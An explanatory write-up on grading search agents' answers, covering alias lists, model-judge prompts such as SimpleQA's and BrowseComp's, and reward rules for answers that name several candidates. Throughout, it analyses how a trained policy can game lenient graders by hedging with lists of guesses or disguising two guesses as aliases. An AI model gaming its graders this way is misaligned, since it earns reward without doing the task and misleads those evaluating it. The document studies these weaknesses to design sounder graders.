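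String matching is still cheaper and more consistent, and anyone can inspect and correct an alias list. *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-grained Search Agent Supervision* (2025) uses string matching to reward an agent for mentioning the right entities in its reasoning, because a more flexible matcher might reward text that only sounds plausible.

Graders can use both string matching and a model judge. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* found that sending the judge only the answers that failed exact match gave similar results to sending it all of them. The string match can safely run first if it accepts only whole answers and the list of accepted answers is correct.

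### True aliases and different answers

An alias refers to the same thing as the reference answer, so whatever is true of one is true of the other. The table applies this test to the most troublesome cases.

| Case | Reference answer | Response | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former name | Sun Life Stadium | Joe Robbie Stadium | Yes |
| Transliteration | Tchaikovsky | Chaikovskii | Yes |
| Abbreviation | World Health Organization | WHO | Yes |
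| Pen name | Samuel Clemens | Mark Twain | Yes |
| Part for the whole | Rufus and Chaka Khan | Rufus | Usually not |
| Parent for subsidiary | Instagram | Meta | No |
| Broader place | Paris | France | No |
| Narrower place | Florida | Miami Gardens | No |
| Shared name | Orange Bowl, the stadium | Orange Bowl, the annual game | No, despite identical strings |

The first four are true aliases as long as the question asks for the thing itself and not for one of its names. If a question asks for Samuel Clemens's pen name, only "Mark Twain" is correct, even though both names refer to the same person.

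Transliterations become more common when agents read sources in several languages. In *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) took a version of BrowseComp with a fixed set of documents and translated the evidence, including proper nouns, into languages such as Japanese and Yoruba. The questions and expected answers stayed in English, so an agent had to convert the names back. The researchers considered the original judges, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1, unsuitable for this setting and switched to GPT-5.4 with a new prompt.

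Careful readers can disagree about whether an answer that names only part of the reference is correct. When asked who sang "Tell Me Something Good", a model answered "Rufus", but the reference answer was "Rufus and Chaka Khan". Chaka Khan sang in Rufus, and Si and colleagues could not agree on whether the shorter answer would satisfy the person asking.

A response about a company or place can be true but at the wrong level. Google owns YouTube and Alphabet owns Google, so "Who owns YouTube?" has two defensible answers that aren't aliases. *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of factual knowledge in language models, sorts 24 types of question by whether the answer is hard to guess and whether it has a clear level of detail. Seventeen types are hard to guess, and 12 of those, such as where a person was born or who owns something, lack a clear level of detail. Browsing questions need hard-to-guess answers,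 so their writers will often run into this problem. They can avoid it by asking for "the city" or "the parent company" instead of "where" or "who".

Model judges are also unreliable at this. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes accepted "Western Europe" for "Central Germany", or "2018" for "March 25, 2018" when the question called for a date.

String comparison can't distinguish two things that share a name. "Orange Bowl" is the name of both a demolished stadium and a college football game that moved in 1996 to the stadium later named Sun Life Stadium. A grader can tell which one an agent means only from the question or the rest of the response.

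Some valid answers are not aliases of the reference answer. One *Jeopardy!* clue asked about a capital that a Russian anarchist had described in the nineteenth century. The reference answer was Moscow, but the capital at that time was Saint Petersburg, and the show's panel eventually accepted it. Adding "Saint Petersburg" to a list of aliases for Moscow would have fixed that verdict but caused wrong ones on other questions. It should be recorded as a second correct answer to that question.

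### How an alias list causes false positives

Si and colleagues give examples of three ways an added name can be wrong. In one, the database mistakenly listed "France" as an alias of Paris, so a grader would accept "France" as the answer to a question about the French city where a torch relay started. If a database often listed countries as aliases of their cities, training against it would reward a policy for giving less specific answers.

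The second kind of error comes from context. "III" can mean 3, but the "III" in "APG III", the name of a plant classification, does not answer a question about how many groups a study reclassified. The third kind occurs when the question asks for one particular name. When the answer was Everton's semi-official nickname, "the people's club", an automatically expanded list also accepted "Everton F.C.", which the question had almost stated.

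When a grader accepts any response that contains a listed name, short names can match by accident. The string "3" occurs in "1943", and "US" occurs in "museum" if the grader ignores case. In the audit reported in *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, 15.68% of questions had an accepted answer of four characters or fewer, and 3.30% had one of at most two. Each name added to the list creates another chance of an accidental match, so long lists are safer with whole-answer matching.

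### Names from the question writer and names from the judge

A person writing a question can check each alias against the question's wording. If the question asks for the stadium's name in 2010, the writer would leave out "Joe Robbie Stadium", but an alias list taken from a database would include it. The writer can also add obscure names found while researching the answer. The grader then uses the same list for every attempt.

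Its weakness is that it lacks names adopted later. Google stopped accepting changes to Freebase in 2015, a year before Sun Life Stadium became Hard Rock Stadium, so a grader relying on Freebase alone would reject the current name. A judge trained on recent text could probably match the two names without looking them up.

A judge's memory can override the reference answer. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answers in four datasets with wrong ones and asked 13 model judges to grade by the new references. Many judges rejected responses that matched them. When the replacement was a randomly chosen answer of the same type, GPT-4o's grading accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

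Random replacements are an extreme test, since they often make no sense as answers. When the replacements were plausible wrong names on PopQA, a dataset mostly about people and other entities, GPT-4o lost 10.9 points, while the other six judges in the main comparison lost at most 1.4. The problem was worse when the new reference was a famous person, and more detailed instructions did not fix it.

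Browsing questions tend to concern obscure things, so a conflict with the judge's strong beliefs is less likely, but the judge is also less likely to have learned the aliases. Giving the judge a list of aliases written with the question addresses the second problem. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues do this, as does *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), a study of answers over several turns of conversation. Both still allow equivalent names that are not on the list.

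### How often graders reject correct answers

Studies report false negatives in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is the share of correct answers that a grader rejects, which is n in the formula for a measured score. The other is the share of rejected answers that were correct, which also depends on how often the model answers correctly.

The best-known recent figure for correct answers being rejected comes from *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which examined 226,000 answers to mathematics problems that a rule-based checker had rejected. Two language models independently agreed that 38.5% of them were correct, and a manual review of 200 of these found only one mistake. The main cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in the response or the reference, followed by formatting and notation. Xu and colleagues then built a small model that re-examines only the checker's rejections.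 The same mathematical expression can be written in many ways, so the rate for entity names could be quite different.

Model judges reject correct answers too. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of questions about legislation, two of the researchers graded GPT-4o's answers alongside a model judge. The judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%. Some of the wrong rejections were answers that agreed with the facts but gave less detail than the reference.

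The next table makes these results comparable. The exact-match rows count the aliases from Si and colleagues as correct. The figures in these rows are minimums because no alias list is complete.

| Grader and material | Correct answers rejected | Rejected answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match, Natural Questions | at least 4% | at least 2% |
| Exact match, TriviaQA | at least 9% | at least 10% |
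| Rule-based checker, mathematics (Xu and colleagues) | not reported | 38.5% |
| Model judge, legislation (*Beyond Case Law*) | 15% | 28% |

The true rates for exact match may be much higher. Si and colleagues cite a contest in which people rated nearly a third of the non-matching answers as definitely or possibly correct.

Other evidence suggests that model judges err towards leniency. For *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1.3 million graded responses and removed those on which several model judges agreed. Human annotators labelled about 5,000 of the remaining responses and found most of them wrong, which Liu and colleagues read as a possible tendency towards false positives. This does not contradict the legal study, because the sample excluded mistakes that all the judges shared, and the direction of error probably depends on the prompt and the kind of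 answer.

The disputes became a benchmark of 2,817 cases, 354 of them with short text answers like those of browsing questions. GPT-4.1 judged 83.1% of these correctly, and the largest CompassVerifier, a model trained for grading, judged 88.4% correctly. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which Wu and colleagues used as their reward judge in *MASKSEARCH*, scored 57.9%. That figure exaggerates its weakness, because the benchmark left out the cases on which smaller Qwen2.5 models had agreed, but it does show that a judge can be unreliable on answers where graders disagree.

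None of these rates is specific to aliases in browsing answers. The closest evidence comes from Wan and colleagues, who found that excessive strictness explained most of the disagreements between two judges.

### Grading responses B and C

Response B, "Joe Robbie Stadium", passes at the second step if the list contains the older name. Without a list, the verdict depends on whether the judge model learned that both names refer to the same stadium, even if the prompt explicitly allows aliases.

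Response C, "Joe Robbie Stadium, later called Sun Life Stadium", is harder to grade. The rule that Si and colleagues used would reject it because the whole string doesn't match any name on the list. A grader that accepts any response containing a listed name would accept C, but it would also accept D.

The list becomes useful if the grader first extracts the separate names and looks up each one. Both names in C are on the list, so C has one candidate and earns the reward. In D, "Sun Life Stadium" is on the list but "the Orange Bowl" is not. A missing name doesn't prove there is a second candidate, since "Hard Rock Stadium" is missing from the Freebase aliases too. The grader can therefore ask a model judge only whether the missing name refers to the same building as Sun Life Stadium. Hard Rock Stadium is the same building, but the Orange Bowl is not, so D has two candidates.

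If the question instead asks for the stadium's name when it hosted the Super Bowl in February 2010, Response B is wrong, and Response C gives two different answers without saying which name applied then.

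## How judge prompts treat several candidates and vague answers

A model judge grades a browsing answer by extracting the final answer from the response and comparing it with the reference. A careful comparison can't correct a mistake in the extraction. If the judge extracts only "Sun Life Stadium" from Response D, "Sun Life Stadium or the Orange Bowl", it compares two identical names and accepts a hedged answer.

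### Extracting an answer with the reference in view

BrowseComp's grading template requires the judge to extract a final answer before grading it. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes the full template. The judge receives the question, the response and the reference answer. It writes down the response's exact final answer, or "None" if there isn't one. It then explains whether the extracted answer matches the reference, gives a yes or no, and copies out the agent's stated confidence.

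The judge reads the whole prompt before it writes anything, so it has already seen the reference answer when it extracts an answer, even though the template puts the reference after the extraction instruction.

Response D allows three extractions. If the judge copies the whole phrase, the comparison should fail because the phrase is ambiguous. If it writes "None", the comparison also fails. If it writes "Sun Life Stadium", the comparison passes. Because the judge has just read the reference answer, it could easily pick the name that matches.

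The judge's acceptance rate for hedged answers is, in effect, the share of lists from which it picks out the matching name. In the five-candidate example, a rate above one third is enough to make giving the full list worthwhile. Because the template has the judge write down what it extracted, a program can compare that text with the response and flag cases where the judge left out a name.

### Keeping the judge from choosing for the agent

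The easiest protection is to have the model put its final answer in a marked field and show the judge only that field. *ReSearch* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained models to alternate between reasoning and searching Wikipedia, and took the answer from a box at the end of the response. *LiteResearcher* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small search agent on a local collection of 32 million web pages and took the answer from between two tags.

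When answers must go in a specific field, an agent can lose its reward by putting a correct answer in the wrong place. Chen, Li and colleagues therefore gave a reward of 0.1 to responses with the right format but no overlap with the reference, so the policy had a reason to learn the format before it could answer the questions. An answer field also doesn't stop a policy from writing two names in it.

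A length cap limits how many names fit in an answer. Qu and colleagues applied a mild cap before reinforcement learning, when their model was learning from a stronger agent's example searches. They replaced any final answer over 100 characters in those examples with the reference answer. This makes long answers rare at the start of reinforcement learning, so GRPO has few of them to reinforce.

However, no length cap can block Response D, the hedged answer, without also blocking Response C, which is valid. D has 35 characters, and C, "Joe Robbie Stadium, later called Sun Life Stadium", has 49. A cap that blocks D would also block some reference answers, such as "University of Massachusetts Amherst", which has 35 characters and comes from one set of factual questions.

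A more thorough remedy is to extract the answer with a model that sees only the question and the response, not the reference answer. A second call then compares the extracted answer with the reference. The extractor may still reduce a list to one name, but it can no longer choose that name because it matches the reference.

Suppose the extractor picks one name from the list at random. In the same example, naming all five candidates then earns 0.60 / 5, or 0.12, on average, and naming the top two earns 0.35 / 2, or 0.175. Committing to the best candidate earns 0.20. A list never earns more on average than the best single answer, because the average of several probabilities can't exceed the largest of them.

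This holds only if the extractor doesn't use its own knowledge to choose among the candidates. If it picks the most likely name, it does part of the agent's work, and a policy could learn to leave the choice to it. The instructions should therefore ask for every candidate rather than the best one. The method also needs two model calls for each graded response, and if the extractor copies the wrong words, a correct answer fails even when the comparison is accurate.

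Once the extractor returns every candidate, the grader can reject any response with more than one. DeepSearchQA's judge similarly records wrong items alongside the right ones. If the extractor counts names instead of candidates, the rule will also reject responses like Response C, which has two names but only one candidate.

### SimpleQA's rule and its revision

Some prompts deal explicitly with lists of candidate answers. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. A ChatGPT judge labels each response correct, incorrect or not attempted. A response is correct if it contains the whole reference answer and does not contradict it, and incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer, even with hedging.

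The example question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst. Both "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" and "Wout Weghorst and I think van Dijk scored, but I am not totally sure" count as incorrect. The agent that wrote the second response was surer of Weghorst than of van Dijk, but it gets no credit for that.

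The rule has a logical gap. "Sun Life Stadium or the Orange Bowl" does not strictly contradict "Sun Life Stadium", since "X or Y" is true whenever X is. The full prompt covers this gap by including, among its examples of incorrect answers, a response that offers three possible pairs of names for Barack Obama's children, one of them right. A judge that follows the example will reject D, but one that applies only the definition might not.

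In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the question set to 1,000 and revised the judge's prompt. To find weaknesses in the old prompt, they collected responses from several models and had the old judge grade each one ten times, at a setting that makes its output very random. They then read the responses on which the ten verdicts differed most.

The responses that stood out were of four kinds: correct answers with extra information, approximate numbers, claims that the information does not exist, and soft refusals or hedges. One question asks how many years a character in the television series *Severance* worked in his department, and the reference answer is 7. The model replied that he had been there for a very long time but that the show gives no exact number, and the judge's verdicts varied on whether this counted as an attempt. Verdicts vary more often under the random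 setting than they would in normal use, but the variation helps identify responses that the instructions don't clearly say how to grade.

Under the revised prompt, a response may mention several candidates if it commits to one, and the judge grades that one. If it never commits, it counts as not attempted. Haas and colleagues wanted to prevent models from gaining anything by listing possible guesses. They moved the example with three pairs of names from the incorrect category to the not-attempted category. They also told the judge to ignore material beyond the direct answer and added more examples of evasive responses. The prompt grew from 963 to 1,124 words.

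If only correct answers earn reward, the change of label makes no difference to a flat list, which gets 0 either way. It does affect the benchmark score. With c correct answers, i incorrect answers and n questions not attempted, SimpleQA's F-score is

2c / (2c + 2i + n).

An incorrect answer therefore adds twice as much to the denominator as a question not attempted. Suppose a model answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly and, for the rest, lists several candidates without choosing one. Its score is 0.50 if the judge labels those lists incorrect and 0.67 if it labels them "not attempted". A training scheme that rewarded abstention would also reward lists marked "not attempted" if it treated every response with that label as an abstention.

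The revision makes more difference when a response gives a main answer and a fallback, such as "Sun Life Stadium, or failing that the Orange Bowl". Under SimpleQA's original wording, the judge would probably reject this response, because the fallback is a hedged wrong answer. Under the revised wording, the judge ignores the fallback and accepts the response for its correct main answer. The policy then gains nothing by adding fallbacks, as long as the judge never credits one.

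However, hedging raises the agent's expected reward if the judge credits even an occasional fallback. Under a rule that rejects every response with a second candidate, the agent with five candidates gains by adding the other four only if the judge wrongly accepts more than a third of the responses that contain the right one. The revised rule is fairer to an agent that gives a clear answer and admits some doubt, so it suits an evaluation. The stricter rule is safer for training because it still discourages hedging when the judge makes many more errors.

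### Prompts without a rule for lists

BrowseComp's template has no instruction about several candidates. The judge must answer no if the extracted answer is wrong or if there is "any inconsistency, ambiguity, non-equivalency". This strict rule would cover Response D as ambiguous, but only if the extracted answer includes both names, and the template does not say whether it should.

The *ReSearch* prompt is looser. It gives the judge the question, a list of reference answers and the agent's answer, which need not be identical to a reference but should be "semantically same" to at least one of them. A judge could reject "Sun Life Stadium or the Orange Bowl" because it does not mean the same as "Sun Life Stadium", or accept it because one of the two names does. The wording slightly favors rejection, since the whole answer has to match, but it does not clearly rule out acceptance.

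Chen, Li and colleagues used this prompt only for evaluation, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Their training reward was word-overlap F1, which falls when an answer includes extra names. *A²Search* (2025), a training method for ambiguous questions, includes the same prompt.

In July 2026, *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used the same prompt to decide which answers earned a reward when training search agents to decline questions they could not answer. The judge was GPT-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The paper describes the judge's task as evaluating rigorous correctness, but the instructions are the ones from *ReSearch*, with nothing added about lists. A gap in the instructions causes occasional errors in an evaluation, but in training it also gives the policy more reward for answers that exploit it.

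Qu and colleagues also trained on verdicts from a prompt with no rule for lists. Their judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, decides whether the predicted answer is "semantically equivalent" to the stored one and returns "Correct" or "Incorrect". The explicit rules described above come from SimpleQA and its revision, which are benchmarks, while these two training rewards let the judge decide how to treat lists. Two papers are too few to generalize from, but such rules are needed more in training, where a policy can be rewarded for exploiting their absence.

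Both training setups favour short answers. Qu and colleagues trimmed the long answers in their examples, and *To Answer or to Abstain* asks the agent for an answer "preferably in one or few words". This discourages a list of ten stadiums, but a pair such as D is still short enough to pass as a normal answer.

### Vague answers

The prompts are clearer about vague answers. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (June 2026), Park, Cho and Lee trained one model in two roles, searching for evidence and writing the answer. They used exact match for the training reward and a model judge for an additional evaluation. Their prompt tells the judge to accept a match "within a reasonable degree of similarity" but reject an answer that is "too broad, too narrow, or only partially correct".

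Response E, "a football stadium near Miami", is plainly too broad. Response D is harder to classify. It could count as "partially correct" because one of its two names is right, but that phrase more naturally describes an incomplete answer, such as one name where the question asks for two.

With this wording, the judge was still more lenient than exact match. For s3, one of the older methods in the comparison, exact match accepted 7.3% of the answers to Natural Questions and the judge accepted 64.5%. Both graders scored the same method with the same underlying model, so most of the difference presumably comes from answers that contained the right name in a longer phrase. The result is little evidence of how the judge treats hedged answers.

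Park and colleagues' prompt judges whether an answer is too broad by comparing it with the reference answer, whereas SimpleQA's compares it with the question. If a question asks for the city where OpenAI has its headquarters and the reference is "San Francisco, California", SimpleQA's judge should accept "San Francisco", because the question did not ask for the state. A judge that checks whether answers only partially match the reference could reject it. SimpleQA's approach avoids false negatives when the reference contains more detail than the question requires.

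SimpleQA also has a rule for vague numbers. If the reference is 120,000, "more than 50k" counts as not attempted because it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference. Response E is similarly vague, since it is compatible with Sun Life Stadium but does not identify it.

Under the BrowseComp template, the judge can write "None" because a vague response has no exact answer, or it can extract the description and then reject it as ambiguous or not equivalent. Under the *ReSearch* and *LiteResearcher* prompts, the judge compares only meaning. A careful judge should still reject E under either prompt, because a description that fits many stadiums does not mean the same as the name of one, but neither prompt defines how specific an answer has to be.

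### Aliases

None of these prompts has a general rule about other names for the same entity. SimpleQA's comes closest, with instructions that only the meaning matters, that the judge should overlook spelling mistakes in people's names, and that "Michelle" is enough for "Michelle Obama" when the question asks for Barack Obama's wife. These rules help with spelling variants and shortened names, but "Joe Robbie Stadium" is a different kind of alternative name.

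One line in the BrowseComp template may even make the judge less likely to accept aliases. Under it, the judge should not comment on any background to the problem and should focus only on whether the answers match, presumably so that it doesn't solve the question again and overrule the reference. But the fact that "Joe Robbie Stadium" and "Sun Life Stadium" are names for the same stadium is background, and a judge that takes the line literally could leave it out of its reasoning.

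A paper's description of its judge can also differ from the prompt it prints. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) is a set of 335 browsing questions that each depend on a fact less than 90 days old when the set was built. According to the paper, the judge allows abbreviations and aliases and rejects imprecise or partially correct answers. The printed prompt is the BrowseComp template, which mentions neither aliases nor partial answers. The paper also describes a program that reads the verdict by looking for an output that begins with "A" or "B", but the template asks for yes or no.

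The judge may have received instructions that the paper does not print, or the description may state what the designers expected the template to do. Either way, a developer who copies the printed prompt gets no explicit alias rule. That could matter more for *LiveBrowseComp* than for an older benchmark, because a judge is unlikely to have learned the alternative names of something that became public within the last three months.

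The prompt in *Return or Revise?*, which supplies accepted aliases and allows others, shows that the fix is simple.

### What the wording implies for the five responses

The next table applies each prompt to the five responses, assuming the question asks for the place and not its name on a particular date. The verdicts are interpretations of the prompts' wording, not recorded judge outputs. "If recognised" means the verdict depends on whether the judge recognises that the two names refer to the same place.

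| Prompt | A: the reference answer | B: an alias | C: two names, one place | D: two places | E: a vague answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | accept | if recognised | accept | reject (incorrect) | reject (not attempted) |
| SimpleQA Verified | accept | if recognised | accept | reject (not attempted) | reject (not attempted) |
| BrowseComp template, also printed in *LiveBrowseComp* | accept | if recognised | probably accept | reject if both names are extracted | reject |
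| *ReSearch*, reused in *To Answer or to Abstain* | accept | if recognised | accept | unclear | probably reject |
| *LiteResearcher* | accept | if recognised | accept | unclear | probably reject |
| Park and colleagues | accept | if recognised | probably accept | probably reject | reject |

The prompts differ most on D. A developer who wants to train with one of the looser prompts could remove most of the uncertainty by adding a sentence about answers that give several candidates, but it must be worded carefully.

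### Counting entities instead of names

The obvious instruction, "Reject any response that gives more than one answer," fails if the judge counts each name as an answer, because the judge will then reject C as well as D. Rejecting D is intended, but C is a helpful response that gives the older name, which the agent may have found on a web page, and connects it with the later name in the reference answer. A policy trained under this rule would learn to leave out the explanation. If it kept only the older name, its reward would again depend on whether the judge recognised the alias.

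Human assessors faced the same problem long before model judges existed. TREC, a series of text-retrieval contests organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, held its first question-answering contest in 1999. A system could return up to five ranked pieces of text for each question, each limited to 50 or 250 bytes. A 250-byte piece had room for a dozen names.

Ellen Voorhees, who coordinated the contest, reported that assessors marked a piece of text incorrect if it contained several entities of the right kind and did not indicate which was the answer. Her example was a list of names in response to a "who" question. In 2002 the contest began to require a single exact answer and added a separate verdict for text that contained the right answer along with something extra.

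The 1999 rule counts entities, so it rejects D and leaves C alone. A model judge can apply the same idea with a short instruction:

> 1. Copy every name or value the response offers as a possible answer, except those it rules out.
> 2. Group the names that refer to the same entity. Do not rely on the response's claim that two names match.
> 3. Count each group as one candidate. If the question asks for a particular name, count each name separately.
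> 4. Return CORRECT only if there is exactly one candidate and it is the reference answer or another valid name for it. A description that fits several entities is INCORRECT.
> 5. Report the number of candidates with the verdict.

Responses A and B each name one candidate. Response C has two names in one group and passes. Response D has two groups and fails. Response E gives only a description that fits several stadiums, so it fails at the fourth step.

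The warning in the second step prevents a policy from presenting two guesses as one answer by joining them with "also known as". For example, a policy could write "the Orange Bowl, also known as Sun Life Stadium". This has the same form as C, but the names belong to different stadiums, and a judge that accepted the claim would count them as one candidate. The judge has to check whether both names refer to the same thing, using a list of accepted names or its own knowledge.

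Sometimes the judge will be unable to tell whether two names refer to the same thing, such as an obscure village, and the instruction does not cover that case. Rejecting these responses would deny reward to some valid aliases, while accepting them would reward invented ones. A developer could send such cases to a stronger model or one that can search, which would cost little if they were rare.

The instruction also treats a fallback as a second candidate, following the stricter rule that suits training. For an evaluation, a developer could follow Haas and colleagues and grade only the answer the response commits to. In either case, a separate model that does not see the reference answer can do the first step, because a judge might drop the incorrect names from a list at that step.

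### How closely judges follow their instructions

A good rule helps only if the judge applies it. Wei and colleagues checked their SimpleQA judge informally by reading 300 graded responses, 100 with each label, and disagreed with the judge on two.

They also tested the judge on human answers. A person answered 1,000 of the questions, and the judge marked 56 of the answers incorrect. When they read those 56, they found that 15 were right. Assuming the judge accepted no wrong answers, it rejected about 1.6% of the correct ones, so the strict rule on contradictions seems to have caused few false negatives. However, people asked for a short fact tend to give only that fact, and an agent's answers after a long search may be harder to grade.

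Neither check measures how well the judge handles lists, because Wei and colleagues do not report how many of the responses named several candidates. A judge that accepts many hedged answers could still do well on both checks if such answers were rare in the sample, but training can make them common.

The SimpleQA Verified results do not report lists separately either. Their "Hedged" column, which gives 1.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5.4% for GPT-5 and 64.5% for Claude Opus 4, covers every response that the judge marked as not attempted. It therefore counts "I don't know" the same way as a response that names three people without choosing between them. The candidate count in the fifth step of the instruction would separate the two.

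## Partial credit for several candidates, and questions with more than one right answer

Rejecting every response with two candidates is fair only if every question has one right answer, but many have more than one. MuSiQue, a set of questions that each combine several facts from Wikipedia, includes a question about who owns the record label of the performer of "What Kind of Love?" The performer, Rodney Crowell, has released music on more than one label. Warner Music Group, the stored answer, owns one of them, and Sony Music Entertainment owns another. A strict grader gives no credit to an agent that answers only Sony, or to one that names both owners, even though the second agent has found more than the question writer did.

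Browsing questions can have the same problem. Their writers often start from an answer and add conditions until it seems to be the only one that fits. They can easily check that the answer meets the conditions, but proving that nothing else on the web does is much harder.

Partial credit for several candidates is hard to assign correctly. An agent may name two answers because both are right or because it does not know which one is, and the two responses can look identical. If the grader is not given the number of right answers, it has to give both responses the same score.

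### Finding the other right answers

In *A²Search*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025) collected missing answers automatically and then trained a search agent to name every answer its evidence supported. They started with 49,938 questions from MuSiQue, Natural Questions and 2Wiki, which, like MuSiQue, requires combining facts.

First, each of five existing search agents answered every question 16 times, which gave about 3.99 million attempts. If a question has several right answers, some attempts should reach different ones.

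In the second step, a model judge removed answers equivalent to the reference, and a program removed repeated answers. Zhang and colleagues also discarded all 16 of an agent's attempts at a question if none reached the reference answer, assuming that the agent could not solve it. This left 208,829 attempts, or 5.2%.

Four models then checked whether the search results in each remaining attempt supported its answer. The models were told to ignore the agent's reasoning and their own knowledge. Zhang and colleagues kept an answer if at least three of the four models judged it fully supported. To choose this threshold, two co-authors read 100 accepted answers at each possible setting. They agreed that 64% were valid when one vote was enough, 79% with two votes, 96% with three and 99% with four. Requiring all four votes would have kept only 9,655 attempts instead of 19,529.

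In the last step, a model grouped equivalent answers, such as "five" and "5", so that each group counted as one answer with several accepted forms.

The pipeline found alternative answers for 19.0% of questions. The share was 27.6% for MuSiQue, 19.3% for Natural Questions and 7.2% for 2Wiki. Some alternatives differ from the reference only in their level of detail. For a question about where an Ottoman sultan died, the reference is Constantinople and the alternative is Çırağan Palace, which is in Constantinople, so an agent that gives both has not hedged.

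The method would find fewer alternatives for hard browsing questions. An agent that is right 5% of the time has a 44% chance of missing the reference answer in all 16 attempts, and the filter would then discard everything the agent found. The training questions that Wan and colleagues kept are about this hard. Eighty attempts per question would also be expensive if each one took hundreds of searches.

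### A reward for naming every answer

Zhang and colleagues scored responses with answer-level F1, which works like word-overlap F1 but counts whole answers. Precision is the share of the offered answers that are right, and recall is the share of the stored answers that the response offers. A response in the wrong format earned 0, and one in the right format with no correct answer earned 0.1. Any other response earned

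1 − α(1 − F1),

where α sets how much an imperfect F1 costs. They used α = 0.4, so a response with at least one right answer always earned more than 0.6.

When both owners are stored as correct answers to the record-label question, naming only Warner gives a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, and the reward is 0.87. Naming both owners gives a reward of 1.

The stadium question has one stored answer, and Response D, "Sun Life Stadium or the Orange Bowl", also earns 0.87. Response C earns 0.87 too if the agent enters "Joe Robbie Stadium" and "Sun Life Stadium" as separate answers, because two names for one stored answer count as one right answer out of two. Zhang and colleagues chose this rule to prevent a policy from gaining by listing synonyms, which it does, but it also gives C and D the same reward. Merging aliases before counting would restore C's full reward.

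They trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. On four test sets that require combining facts, the larger model had an average F1 of 48.4%, compared with 46.2% for the 32-billion-parameter version of ReSearch. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same questions with only the original reference answers scored 44.4%. This is a better comparison because it isolates the effect of the added answers and the new reward.

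Some of this lead may come from hedging, since the other two models always give a single answer. These test sets store one answer per question, so a pair of answers that includes the stored one gets an F1 of 0.67. The stored answer appeared somewhere in the model's response on 51.2% of questions, 2.8 points more than its average F1. Each list that contains the stored answer loses at least a third of the credit, so the 2.8-point gap means such lists account for at most 8.4% of questions. A grader that rejected every list would therefore have given the model between 42.8% and 48.4%, and the lower part of that range is below both competitors' scores.

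That strict score would be unfair wherever the extra answers were also right. AmbigQA is a better test, because people have annotated its questions with all the answers they could find, 2.1 on average. Without having trained on AmbigQA, the A²Search model scored 48.1% on it, compared with 44.6% for the single-reference model and 44.1% for the large ReSearch model. The method does seem to teach an agent to find additional right answers, but it is unclear how many wrong ones the agent also learns to add.

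### What each rule pays an unsure agent

Suppose the stadium question has one right answer and an agent gives Sun Life Stadium a probability of 0.5, the Orange Bowl 0.3 and a third stadium 0.2. The next table shows the agent's expected reward for naming one, two or all three, starting with the most likely.

| Rule | Credit for a pair with the right answer | One named | Two named | Three named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
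| Reject every list | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/k for k candidates | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Answer-level F1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| A²Search reward, α = 0.4 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Accept every list | 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

If naming k candidates earns 1/k credit, the agent does best by naming only one. Under the A²Search reward, it does best by naming all three. Under plain F1, naming two is slightly better than naming one or three.

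The F1 result follows from a short calculation. Committing to the best candidate has an expected F1 of p₁. A pair that contains the right answer has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, so its expected F1 is (2/3)(p₁ + p₂). The pair is better when

(2/3)(p₁ + p₂) > p₁, which simplifies to p₂ > p₁/2.

Adding a second candidate therefore raises the expected score when it is more than half as likely as the first. Here 0.3 is more than half of 0.5, so the Orange Bowl is worth adding. In general, adding a candidate to a list of k raises the expected score when its probability is greater than the list's total probability divided by k + 1. The threshold for the third stadium is 0.8/3, or about 0.27, so at 0.2 it is not worth adding.

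The A²Search reward lowers the threshold a lot. Counting the 0.1 it gives for a wrong answer, adding a second candidate raises the expected reward when p₂ is greater than p₁ × α/(2.7 − α). At α = 0.4, the second candidate has to be only 17% as likely as the first. The threshold is 8% at α = 0.2 and 42% at α = 0.8.

Zhang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model with α set to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and counted the answers it gave. At 0.2, the policy quickly learned to list many answers. At 0.4 it settled on a moderate number, and at 0.8 on almost exactly one. This is unusually direct evidence that the penalty for an extra answer changes how often a search agent lists several. Because the reward used exact match, a lenient judge can't explain the difference between the settings, but the result also doesn't show how a policy would respond to a model judge.

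Their own figures appear to contradict their conclusion that the model trained at α = 0.4 gives several answers when a question needs them and avoids unnecessary ones. For each test set, the next table compares the share of questions for which the pipeline found alternative answers with the share for which the trained model gave more than one answer.

| Test set | Questions with alternatives found | Questions given several answers |
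|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 19.7% | 47.1% |
| PopQA | 14.7% | 25.0% |
| Natural Questions | 12.7% | 25.8% |
| HotpotQA | 11.1% | 27.8% |
| 2Wiki | 8.6% | 21.2% |
| Bamboogle | 8.0% | 13.6% |
| TriviaQA | 7.0% | 15.4% |

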